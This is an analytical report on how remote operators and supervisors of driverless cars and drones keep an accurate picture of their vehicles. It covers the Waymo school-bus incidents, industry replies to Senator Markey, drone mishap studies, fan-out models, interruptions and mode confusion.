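Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November.

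In these cases the process-model inconsistency was in the car's software, which represented the bus as needing room to move when the bus was stopped to load children. In January, a person supplied the false information. The unsafe movement was the same both times, so counting only the movements would mix two problems that need different remedies.

Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street, but the violations continued. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how many involved a remote agent. It also marked the total number of incidents as confidential,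 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### Advice and control

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo disputes that its agents control cars. The company says that its pooled agents only answer requests, and that the car's driving system can use or reject what they send.

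Other companies described similar arrangements to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles on 3 February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo added in its reply that exchanges with its agents typically last only seconds and that the agents play no part in avoiding collisions, which the car does by itself.

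Tesla is the exception. In its reply, Tesla says its operators can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles an hour. They can start only when the car is stationary and the connection is good. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla's crash filings with NHTSA include one classified as a remote operator collision. The classification indicates that a remote operator was moving the car, but not what that person believed about its surroundings.

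Waymo's distinction is fair, and it changes how an analyst should describe the Austin case. The agent in Michigan could not steer the car or press its accelerator. If the car is the controller, the agent's "No" was feedback, much like a reading from a faulty sensor, and the car's process model became or stayed false when the software accepted it. The agent's mental model still matters under this description, because a mistake in it can pass into the car's process model.

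The line between advice and control is less clear for other requests. The tasks of Waymo's agents range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A suggested path is close to a command, even if the car can reject it.

### Could the car have rejected the answer?

The companies' main reassurance is that their vehicles will not act on bad advice. Aurora wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only when they can do so safely. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its driving system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. According to Motional, its cars check their surroundings at the moment of the manoeuvre and will not proceed if an object is in the planned path. Nuro made a similar promise.

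Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this in every software release. In its example, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Zoox promised that its cars would also refuse unsafe advice, including advice from an agent whose video or audio is out of date.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's staff, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It does, but more for answers to factual questions than for suggested paths. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, which can detect a cyclist in the way. Checking a factual answer is much harder, since the car may have sent the question because its sensor data left the answer unclear.

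The Waymo on East Oltorf Street drove through without a crash, so its lane was presumably clear and a check for obstacles would probably have found nothing wrong. The law makes drivers wait for a school bus because a child nobody can see yet may step out. Waymo noted in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a stopped bus. That ability does protect pedestrians, but it is supposed to be a backup to waiting for the bus.

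The software may also have already had a correct estimate of the bus's signals, since the car had stopped and Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, which it calls "a helpful safety redundancy". If so, the software let a wrong answer override a correct estimate. That would weaken Waymo's assurance more than if the car had nothing to check the answer against. Asking for help makes a stationary car safer only if the car stays put when the answer conflicts with its own estimate.

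One failure can't show how often the checks work. When a car rejects a bad suggestion, nobody issues a citation or investigates, so the public mostly hears about the failures. A count of rejected suggestions, with the reasons for each rejection, would be better evidence than the companies' promises or a single school bus incident.

### How old is the agent's view?

Markey's letters asked 14 questions, and his staff followed up with the companies before publishing at the end of March 2026. The findings therefore depend on what the companies chose to disclose. They include figures for latency, the time that a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. These are the one-way figures, in milliseconds:

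| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 for US agents, 250 for agents abroad | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. The remote-driving figure is a poor guide to that limit, because a remote assistance agent usually answers a question about a car that is stopped or moving slowly.

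The time an agent spends looking and thinking probably matters more than network delay. Waymo says the average time between a request and the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds". At 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, another car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds and nearly 80 metres in five seconds. Even with an excellent connection, an agent can correctly judge that the road is clear and send an answer that is no longer true when it arrives. That is a good reason for the car to check the road again before it moves.

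High latency seems unlikely to explain the wrong answer in Austin, a possibility Markey's staff ask about. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical latency for agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds, too short a time for a parked bus to change much. A connection fault could have left an old image on the screen, but that would be a different problem from ordinary latency.

They also ask whether the agent had a US driving licence. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need only a local licence. The concern is reasonable for advice that depends on traffic law, but it doesn't fit the Austin case well, because the agent was in the United States and was answering a prompt about what the bus was doing, not about what Texas law required.

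### How often do agents get it wrong?

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often the agents give wrong answers, because the public knows neither the number of wrong answers nor the total number of answers. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents help the vehicles.

Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. One consequential wrong answer a week from its agents would be one error in 4,000 requests if one ride in a hundred needs help, or one in 400,000 if every ride needs help once. The published figures are compatible with both rates. The first would be alarming for questions about school buses, but the second might be better than most people could manage at the roadside.

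The number of wrong answers is just as hard to find. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles that fail to stop, and Koopman says this is the main reason so many of the reports come from Austin. In Atlanta, people have to see it happen. A wrong answer about a delivery van or traffic cones is unlikely to become public, particularly if nothing bad happens as a result.

Motional gave Markey one statistic on the subject: the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual static obstacles has fallen from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent. The mix of requests has therefore changed, but without totals it is unclear whether the cars need less help.

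Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Aurora did not answer the question and repeated that its specialists only give advice. May Mobility treated the details as confidential and referred Markey to NHTSA's crash data. Those data would not include a case like the one in Austin, where there was no crash.

The companies hold records that could support an estimate. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software. May Mobility regularly searches its database for sessions that an agent could have handled better, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. A regulator with access to a random sample of sessions could compare each operator's answer with what the vehicle's cameras showed at the time. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's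 practices and says he is working on legislation.

### Older cases from military and border drones

The best-known drone accident of this kind involved a single aircraft. In April 2006, a Predator B patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its ground station had two similar consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for operating its camera. When the flying console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the camera console.

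Each console had a lever whose function depended on the console's role. On the camera console it adjusted the camera, but once that console took over the flying, the same lever could shut off the engine's fuel. The checklist called for matching the controls before the transfer, but the pilot had not followed it. The lever was in the shut-off position when the camera console took over, so the engine stopped.

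According to federal investigators, the pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The pilot then deliberately cut the radio link, because the aircraft was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing and flying a set route until someone regained contact. That would have been a sensible way to gain time if the engine had been working, but without engine power the aircraft could not climb.

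Nogales is better evidence than Austin that a wrong mental model can lead to a bad command, because the investigators had the pilot's account of what the pilot knew. Nogales can't show what happens when one person is responsible for several aircraft. But the change of console resembles a handover within a fleet, since in both cases someone takes over a vehicle whose controls may not be set as they expect.

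*A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) examined 88 mishaps involving human error in the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predators and MQ-9 Reapers between 2006 and 2011. Over their service lives, the Predator had 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and the Reaper had 4.58.

The original investigators had classified the errors under a military scheme with four levels (unsafe acts, preconditions, supervision and organisational influences) divided into 20 subcategories. As a check, a specialist in aerospace medicine and an aerospace physiologist also coded mishaps, and their agreement with the investigators was moderate to good.

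Crews fly both types of aircraft from the same ground station, so Taranto could test whether the kinds of error differed between aircraft. They differed very little, and only one subcategory, organisational climate, remained in the more detailed statistical model. Taranto concluded that human performance requirements should be tied to the ground station, not the aircraft.

The conclusion is plausible and consistent with what happened at Nogales, but the data do not establish it. Every crew in the study used the same ground station, so the results would look much the same whether the station caused the errors or pilots made similar errors at any station.

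The coding reveals even less about beliefs. The scheme has subcategories for perception errors, for errors of judgement and decision-making, and for cognitive factors, but none records both what the pilot believed and what was true. If a pilot wrongly thinks the engine is running and responds sensibly to that belief, the error could come under any of the three, depending on how the investigator interprets it. A pilot who understands the situation correctly but chooses badly could be put in the same subcategory. A tally of these codes therefore can't show how often pilots held mistaken beliefs.

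Taranto also included only mishaps in which investigators had found human error, so the 88 cases don't show what share of all mishaps involved it. The analysis covered aircraft type, phase of flight, mishap severity and whether the mishap arose in operations or maintenance. It didn't include the number of aircraft each pilot was controlling, so the study can't be used to compare pilots who controlled one aircraft with any who controlled several.

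## Why does the picture go out of date when one person watches several vehicles?

An operator can watch a single drone continuously, but an operator who divides attention equally among four can watch each for at most a quarter of the time. For the rest, the operator has to rely on memory and prediction while the drone keeps flying. Accident records rarely show how many vehicles an operator was supervising, so most of the evidence on divided attention comes from simulators.

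*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes how a loop of commands and feedback keeps the operator's picture current. An operator can maintain this loop continuously with one robot, but with several must neglect the others to attend to one. How inaccurate the picture becomes therefore depends on how long each vehicle goes without attention and how much happens to it in that time.

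### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers first estimated how many vehicles one person can manage from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. They called the resulting estimate fan-out (FO):

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each drone can fly unattended for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of the operator's time. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 600 seconds before it needs attention again, enough to deal with ten others. The fan-out is therefore 600/60 + 1, or 11.

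With 11 drones, the operator has to work for all 660 seconds of every cycle, and each drone has to need help just as the operator finishes with the one before. Neither is realistic. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the same operator could manage only seven of these drones, even if their requests were perfectly spaced.

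Cummings and Mitchell's own objection was that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone that needs help may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They added this wait time (WT) to the bottom of the fraction:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 140 seconds before it gets attention, the fan-out becomes 600/(60 + 140) + 1, which is 4. The drones are as reliable as before, and the operator works just as fast after turning to one, but the limit has dropped by seven vehicles. (A drone also waits while the operator works out what is wrong with it. Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as part of interaction time, so it is already in the formula.)

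The revised formula is cruder than it looks because it treats the time drones spend waiting as if the operator had spent it on them. The division in the original formula makes sense because an operator can interact with only one vehicle at a time, but waiting doesn't use up the operator's time in the same way. In the example with four drones, the operator interacts with them for only 240 seconds of each 800-second cycle. Wait time also depends on fleet size, since a lone drone never has to queue, so a figure from a trial with four drones may not hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction of how many vehicles a person could control, and that seems the right way to take it.

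### Twelve operators with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulator. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment much more fully.

Twelve people aged 20 to 42 took part. Nine were military officers or officer trainees and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operational experience with drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy 19 targets at set times. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator had to steer them around new threats, revise the plan when orders changed and, in most versions of the software, arm and fire the weapons. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with seven replanning events and a busier one with 13.

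The researchers compared four versions of the software, each used by three people.

| Version | Support for the operator |
|---|---|
| Manual | The schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | The same schedule as a timeline for each drone |
| Active | The timeline, plus warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for relieving them |
| Super active | The timeline, plus automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

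Drones waited a mean of 81.5 seconds while the operator was working on them, 35.0 seconds in queues and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. These are probably totals for a session, not single waits. Unnoticed waiting made up 69 per cent of the total, and Cummings and Mitchell report that its share was 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The times don't transfer directly to real flying, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time.

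The share of unnoticed waiting rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell see a trend in this, but Mitchell and colleagues report that the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), so it could easily be chance. The total amount of unnoticed waiting did clearly rise with workload.

When the researchers put the waits from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the software. The 36 per cent fall was for the version that fired automatically. Its operators had the least to do but still left drones waiting without noticing.

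The time a drone waits unnoticed has a large effect on the fan-out that the formula gives. In the earlier example, suppose that a drone waits 20 of its 140 seconds in a queue and the other 120 unnoticed, roughly the ratio in the experiment. Eliminating the queue would raise the fan-out only from 4 to 4.3, whereas noticing every problem at once would raise it to 8.5. The real gain from noticing problems at once would be somewhat smaller, because some of those drones would then have to queue.

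### Why the planning aid backfired

In the busier session, the active version, with its warnings and suggestions, produced the longest waits and the worst performance, although the researchers had expected it to keep operators well informed.

The timeline highlighted periods, up to 15 minutes ahead, when several drones would need the operator at once, and the software suggested moving a target's deadline. Accepting a suggestion removed that conflict but sometimes created another. Operators fixated on improving the whole upcoming schedule and repeatedly asked to change target times, while drones that already needed help went without it. Several difficult replanning events then piled up late in the session.

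Only three people used the active version, so one unusually keen planner could account for much of this. Differences in unnoticed waiting across the four software versions were not statistically significant. The comparison between the quieter and busier sessions is more reliable because all 12 people did both.

The lost-awareness category is also flawed because nobody measured noticing directly. The researchers assumed that an operator was attending to whichever drone they had selected. They counted a wait as interaction if the waiting drone was selected, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one promptly afterwards. They counted nearly everything else as lost awareness, including fixed penalties such as 30 seconds for a missed target. An operator who saw a drone waiting but chose to answer a commander's message first might therefore be recorded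 as not having noticed it. Cummings and Mitchell describe this category as time when the operator was not engaged in any other task, which seems inconsistent with their account of people absorbed in a schedule. The 263.7 seconds is probably a high estimate of the time lost through not noticing.

Unnoticed waiting had a very strong negative correlation with performance scores (−0.894), but part of that comes from how the two were measured, since a missed target both lowered the score and added to the wait.

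One result connects an outdated picture with a dangerous command. During the mission, headquarters cancelled some targets by sending a red message with a sound. Drones fired on cancelled targets once in the 12 quieter sessions and seven times in the 12 busier ones. The busier sessions nominally had three cancellations each and the quieter ones two, which is not enough to explain the difference. It is unclear from the counts whether the operators missed the message or read it and then forgot.

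### How quickly beliefs go stale

In Cummings and Mitchell's scheme, waiting starts when a vehicle needs help. The operator's picture can be wrong before then, or even if the vehicle never needs help, as when drone C stopped for a crane and later carried on by itself. A rough calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than experimental data, shows how often this might happen.

Suppose each vehicle changes unannounced, for instance by stopping or diverting, once every 600 seconds on average, so the rate of change is λ = 1/600 per second. The operator checks the vehicles in rotation and spends 20 seconds on each. With N vehicles, the operator returns to the same one every T = 20N seconds.

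Immediately after a check, the operator's belief about that vehicle is correct. If changes happen at random, the chance that it is still correct t seconds later is e^(−λt). At a random moment, the time since the last check is equally likely to be anything between zero and T, and the average of e^(−λt) over that range is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The chance that the belief is stale is what remains:

P(stale) = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

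| Vehicles | Seconds between checks | Chance that a given belief is stale | Chance that at least one is stale | Average number of stale beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 6% | 23% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 160 | 12% | 65% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 240 | 18% | 91% | 2.1 |

An operator watching 12 vehicles instead of four has, on average, about eight times as many stale beliefs, because there are three times as many beliefs and each is nearly three times as likely to be wrong. Even without any lapse of attention, an operator with 12 vehicles is wrong about at least one of them nearly all the time, and the average is about two.

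The calculation favours the operator by assuming that they do nothing except check, and that each check reveals any change. If giving commands takes up half the operator's time, each rotation takes twice as long, and the chance that a given belief is stale rises to 12 per cent with four vehicles and 31 per cent with 12. If the operator checks continuously but notices a change only half the time, the figures are 17 and 38 per cent. Assuming that operators miss half the changes may not be too pessimistic. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a study by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30 per cent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans.

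In other respects the calculation overstates how out of date the operator's picture becomes. A sensible operator looks more often at the drone with the old battery instead of checking in strict rotation. Operators also predict what the drones will do between checks, so one who knows that a drone hovers for a minute at each delivery will not be misled when it stops there.

Real changes are also less independent than the calculation assumes. An airspace closure like the one in Smith and colleagues' study can affect several drones at once. If changes cluster this way, the operator's picture may be fully accurate more often than the table suggests, but when it is wrong, it is likely to be wrong about several vehicles.

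Alerts would greatly reduce the number of stale beliefs. Suppose the display announces nine changes out of ten and the operator takes in each announcement immediately. Each vehicle then changes unannounced only once every 6,000 seconds. With 12 vehicles, the chance that a given belief is stale falls from 18 to 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one is stale falls from 91 to 21 per cent. However, the operator now gets an alert about every 56 seconds. If each takes 20 seconds to deal with, alerts take up more than a third of the operator's time, and each one draws attention away from another vehicle.

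### Turning from one vehicle to another

Only part of a 20-second check is useful, because the operator first has to catch up on the vehicle's situation. Crandall and Cummings divide interaction time into orienting to the robot's situation, deciding what to tell it, and giving the command through the interface. They define switching time separately, as the time the operator takes to decide which robot to turn to. If orienting takes five seconds per vehicle, an operator with 12 vehicles spends one minute of each four-minute rotation remembering or working out where each one had got to.

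A five-second delay after switching tasks is plausible. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Squire and colleagues, based on a simulated game with teams of robots, in which switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Switching between attack and defence caused a similar delay. More basic laboratory research has consistently found that people are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch, though some evidence suggests that a chance to prepare reduces these effects.

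Nobody knows how much of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from reorientation. Their software tracked the cursor and the controls, so they could tell when an operator had selected a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation. This also matters for safety, because an operator can give a drone a command as soon as they select it, even before they understand its situation.

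Operators also miss changes that happen around the time they switch between vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitored video from one drone and one ground vehicle. From time to time, the icon of a target they had already found moved elsewhere on the map. Half of these moves happened when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed, and the rest while people were concentrating on the drone. People detected few of the moves, a failure psychologists call change blindness, and they did especially badly when the status bar flashed.

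In this experiment, a flashing status bar seems to have drawn attention away from a change elsewhere, even though a designer might add such a signal to help the operator keep track of the ground vehicle. Checking the map afterwards only partly helps, because an ordinary map shows where an icon is now, and the operator has to remember where it was before to realise that it has moved.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring and problem-solving require different kinds of attention. People monitoring for alerts expect distraction and stay sensitive to it, while people concentrating on a problem become less sensitive to everything else. The operator who studied drone D's camera for half a minute, while C hung motionless in front of a crane, was properly concentrating on a problem. Supervising a fleet requires both kinds of attention, and it isn't obvious that training could remove the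 conflict.

Gradual changes are even harder to notice. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a robot with a slightly miscalibrated direction sensor drifts further and further off course, with no single event for the operator to see. An operator who checks every four minutes may see little change from one check to the next until the robot is far from where it should be.

Agents who assist driverless taxis from a shared pool switch to an unfamiliar car with every request, so reorienting themselves may well take up a larger part of an exchange that lasts only seconds.

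### Interruptions

An operator can choose when to move on to the next drone in a rotation, but not when a message or alert will arrive. Much research on interruptions concerns tasks like writing, where the text hasn't changed when the writer returns. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021) contrasts such tasks with driving and air traffic control, where the situation keeps changing during the interruption. After a long interruption, an accurate memory of the earlier situation may even be misleading. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, therefore treat recovery as detecting what changed in the meantime, which people do poorly.

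*Situation Awareness Recovery* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on this process. In the first, people watched short videos of someone else performing a supervisory control task. The researchers interrupted some of the viewers and then gave everyone a questionnaire about the situation. In the second, people supervised vehicles themselves, guiding them to their targets. Some had to break off for a visual search task in a different panel of the screen, and others worked without interruption.

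After an interruption, people took longer to resume the task. They looked at more objects, for a shorter time each, and were more likely to return to objects they had already looked at. Gartenberg and colleagues explain this with a theory called memory for goals. According to the theory, memories of goals and plans decay during the interruption, so people scan more to compensate, and seeing a familiar object again helps them remember what they had intended to do with it.

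If they are right, an interruption delays an operator for longer than it lasts, because the operator has to look over the fleet again before carrying on. This would presumably take longer with a larger fleet. The experiments don't show how long the delay would be in practice, partly because the interrupting task had nothing to do with the vehicles. In a real fleet, the interruption is often another vehicle, which might be less disruptive if the operator can keep the whole map in view, or more disruptive if the two vehicles are easy to confuse.

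Other interruptions have similar effects. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (2024), answering a telephone significantly reduced people's situation awareness in a simulated air traffic control task. Chen and colleagues report an earlier study by Cummings in which instant messages distracted people who were supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles. When they returned to the missiles, they were less aware of the missiles' situation. Operators can't simply ignore calls and messages, because these may contain the information needed to correct their picture.

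Chen and colleagues, drawing on a theory of Donald Norman's, suggest that interruptions are most disruptive when a person is forming a plan or judging how it turned out. For the operator of drones A to D, a message about D might be most disruptive when they are halfway through checking a proposed route for B. When they return to the route, they have to work out which parts they had checked and whether those checks still hold.

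Because the picture depends so much on where the operator has looked, some researchers have tried to track it through eye movements. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), in *Single operator, multiple robots*, based a model of situation awareness on the eye movements of an operator with several robots. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, then combined eye movements with the idea behind fan-out. Ordinary fan-out is a single figure for a whole system, but an operator may be comfortable at one moment and overloaded a minute later. Their model used changes in time pressure and where the operator was looking to predict when the operator would fail to prevent damage to a drone in a hazard area.

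When Breslow and colleagues used the model to alert operators to threats it predicted they would miss, the rate of damage was half that of a control group without alerts. This is good evidence that how operators divide their attention affects what happens to the vehicles, but weaker evidence for the model itself, because simpler alerts, such as a warning whenever any drone approached a hazard, might also have helped. An eye tracker also can't establish what an operator has understood, since someone may look straight at drone C without taking in that it has stopped.

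### The wrong vehicle

Delays and missed changes leave the operator with outdated beliefs about a vehicle. An operator who moves quickly between similar vehicles can also apply current information about one vehicle to another. Suppose the operator has just spent a minute with drone D, which is flying into a headwind and will have to turn back early. The next drone, B, is flying the same type of route on the sheltered side of a hill. If the operator thinks B has D's problem, they may recall B unnecessarily. If they think D is flying in B's sheltered conditions, they may leave D out until its battery runs down.

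Norman observed that people mix up similar devices, so this kind of error is likely, and the memory-for-goals theory suggests one way it could happen. If a familiar cue revives the plan that goes with it, a low-battery symbol that looks identical for all four drones could revive the plan for the wrong drone. This is a guess, because Gartenberg and colleagues' results cover how people scan the screen and how long they take to resume, not whether they mix up two vehicles' plans.

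The operator can also know exactly what each drone needs and still send the command to the wrong one. In Crandall and Cummings's simulator, people took control of a robot by clicking a button with its number, such as UV1 or UV2, and then set its destination. Operators in the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues also had to select a drone before they could change its plan. A command therefore goes to whichever vehicle was selected last. The operator has to keep track of that selection too, and it changes more often than almost anything else in the picture.

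Suppose the operator means to send B to a landing site but still has C selected. C abandons its delivery and turns across another drone's route, while B, which has a low battery, gets no command. One click has produced two unsafe control actions, giving C the command and not giving it to B. The operator's picture of both drones is then wrong because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, people tend to assume a machine has done what they told it to do. The operator is likely to believe that B is flying to the landing site and that C is still making its delivery, and so has little reason to look at either.

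It is hard to say how often operators send a command to the wrong drone. Mitchell and colleagues counted attacks on cancelled targets, which is a different error, and their categories of waiting would not reveal a misdirected command. If such a command left the intended drone waiting, the delay could easily count as lost awareness, even though the operator had noticed the problem and tried to fix it.

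Pooled agents seem less likely to make this error when the system opens the right car's cameras with each request, since they don't have to select the car. They could still carry over assumptions from earlier requests. An agent who has just dealt with several parked delivery vans may be quicker to assume that the next large stationary vehicle is another one. A company could use its existing session records to check whether wrong answers are more common after a run of similar requests.

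## Why do operators misjudge what the automation will do?

An operator who reads a drone's status correctly can still be surprised by what the drone does next if their mental model of it or of the fleet controller is wrong.

Pilots of large drones still report such surprises. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine of them, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial operators. Each pilot described one occasion when they intervened in automated flight and another when the system started or called for the intervention. One complained that speed and height holds can surprise a pilot because "it's doing the opposite to what you asked for", which creates an urge to take control. Another did not trust the aircraft during an incident "because I don't know what it's doing".

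When the pilots talked about losing trust, they mentioned not knowing enough about how the automation works 17 times and not knowing the aircraft's status or mode 16 times. The difference between the two counts means little, since two researchers who coded a sample of the transcripts agreed only moderately. The interviews also record what pilots remember believing, with no flight data to check it against. Each pilot worked in a crew, whereas an operator puzzled by one of four drones may have nobody to ask and three other aircraft to watch.

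### Modes and surprises

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another, and so mispredicts its response. Automation surprise is the broader term for any time the automation does something its operator did not expect.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied both problems in the 1990s, mainly among airline pilots using flight computers. They found that pilots could not keep track of modes just by remembering their own commands, because the automation also changed modes by itself, such as when the plane reached a set altitude. A drone also changes modes by itself when it stops for a crane or diverts because its battery is low.

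People are poor at noticing unexpected mode changes. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Mumaw and colleagues in which airline pilots detected only one of 32. The sample is small and the cockpit displays date from about 2001, so the result is weak evidence about modern drone displays. It does suggest that a mode label on the screen offers little protection against missing a change.

Asking for the operator's consent may not prevent surprises either. In a simulator experiment by Olson and Sarter, also described by Chen and colleagues, the automation had to get the pilot's approval before acting. Pilots under time pressure often consented without noticing conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. The operator of the four drones faces this risk whenever a plan for B also moves C.

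### A test that compares two models

Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test that can find some of these traps before anyone flies. The analyst writes down the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, then does the same for the user's model, using the information in the manual and on the display.

The test runs the two models side by side, starting from matching states. The analyst applies each possible event to both and records the resulting pair of states, until no new pairs appear. A pair is mismatched if the machine's condition in the user's model differs from its true condition in a way that matters for the task. The user's model can be much simpler than the machine, provided it merges only states whose differences don't matter for the task.

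Suppose drone B has these four internal states:

| B's internal state | Display | What "resume" does |
|---|---|---|
| On its delivery route | ROUTE | Nothing |
| Holding for approval | HOLD | B continues on its delivery route |
| Holding for low battery | HOLD | B flies to the nearest landing site |
| Diverting to a landing site | DIVERT | Nothing |

The manual explains that HOLD means the drone is waiting and that "resume" sends it on along its route. An operator who has learned this has one holding state where the machine has two. Running the models together gives the following pairs:

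| Event | What B is doing | What the operator's model predicts | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On its route | On its route | Yes |
| The fleet controller asks for approval | Holding for approval | Holding | Yes |
| The operator presses "resume" | On its route | On its route | Yes |
| The battery falls to its reserve level | Holding for low battery | Holding | Yes |
| The operator presses "resume" | Diverting | On its route | **No** |

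The models diverge at the second "resume". Until then, the operator is right that B is holding. But the operator's model has one holding state where the machine has two, and those two respond differently to the same command. The display changes to DIVERT only after B has turned. An operator who has moved on to drone D will not see the change, and B may cross C's route.

Another sequence could mislead even an operator who knows about both kinds of hold. B stops to wait for approval, and the operator correctly notes the reason but deals with D first. While B hovers, its battery falls to the reserve level and its internal state changes, but the screen shows HOLD throughout.

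Training can't fully solve this, because any rule that predicts the effect of "resume" from the word HOLD will be wrong in one of the two states. The operator could work out the state from the battery reading, but only by remembering the exact reserve level and checking it every time. A better display would show HOLD: APPROVAL or HOLD: BATTERY, so that the operator's model can have two holding states as well:

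| Display | Event | What B does | What the new model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD: APPROVAL | The operator presses "resume" | Continues on its route | Continues on its route |
| HOLD: APPROVAL | The battery falls to its reserve level | Changes to HOLD: BATTERY | Changes to HOLD: BATTERY |
| HOLD: BATTERY | The operator presses "resume" | Diverts | Diverts |

The disagreement has gone, as long as the manual now explains both effects of "resume" and the operator has learned them.

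Degani and Heymann's test also finds commands that work but are missing from the user's model, and commands in the user's model that have no effect on the machine. For example, the manual might not mention that B does not respond to "resume" in high wind.

When formal verification finds no problems, it proves less than it may seem to. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe it as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model of a system", so the proof doesn't cover anything the analyst left out of the model. Scaling is harder for fleets because four drones with four states each have 256 combined states, and 12 drones have almost 17 million. The analyst can check one drone alone if the drones don't affect each other, but they do when a fleet controller slows drone D to let drone A pass.

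The user's model is also idealised, since it contains what someone who had learned the manual perfectly would believe. Real operators forget parts of the manual and pick up other ideas from experience. The test is therefore better at showing that a display will mislead people than at showing that it won't.

### What reliable automation teaches people

Operators learn from experience how often the automation is right and adjust how carefully they check it. Complacency is checking too little because the automation seems to be working. Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence.

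Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid improved their fault-finding and performance on a second task, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it.

An operator should overrule the automation only when their own decision is more likely to be correct. This rule is hard to apply because people judge their own accuracy badly and often overestimate it. How much people rely on an automated aid also depends on when they see its answer. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who judged a scene before seeing the aid's answer tended to keep their own judgement, even when the aid was better. When the answer appeared together with the scene, they relied on the aid too much. A drone operator who opens a proposed plan sees the planner's answer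 immediately, so over-reliance seems the more likely error.

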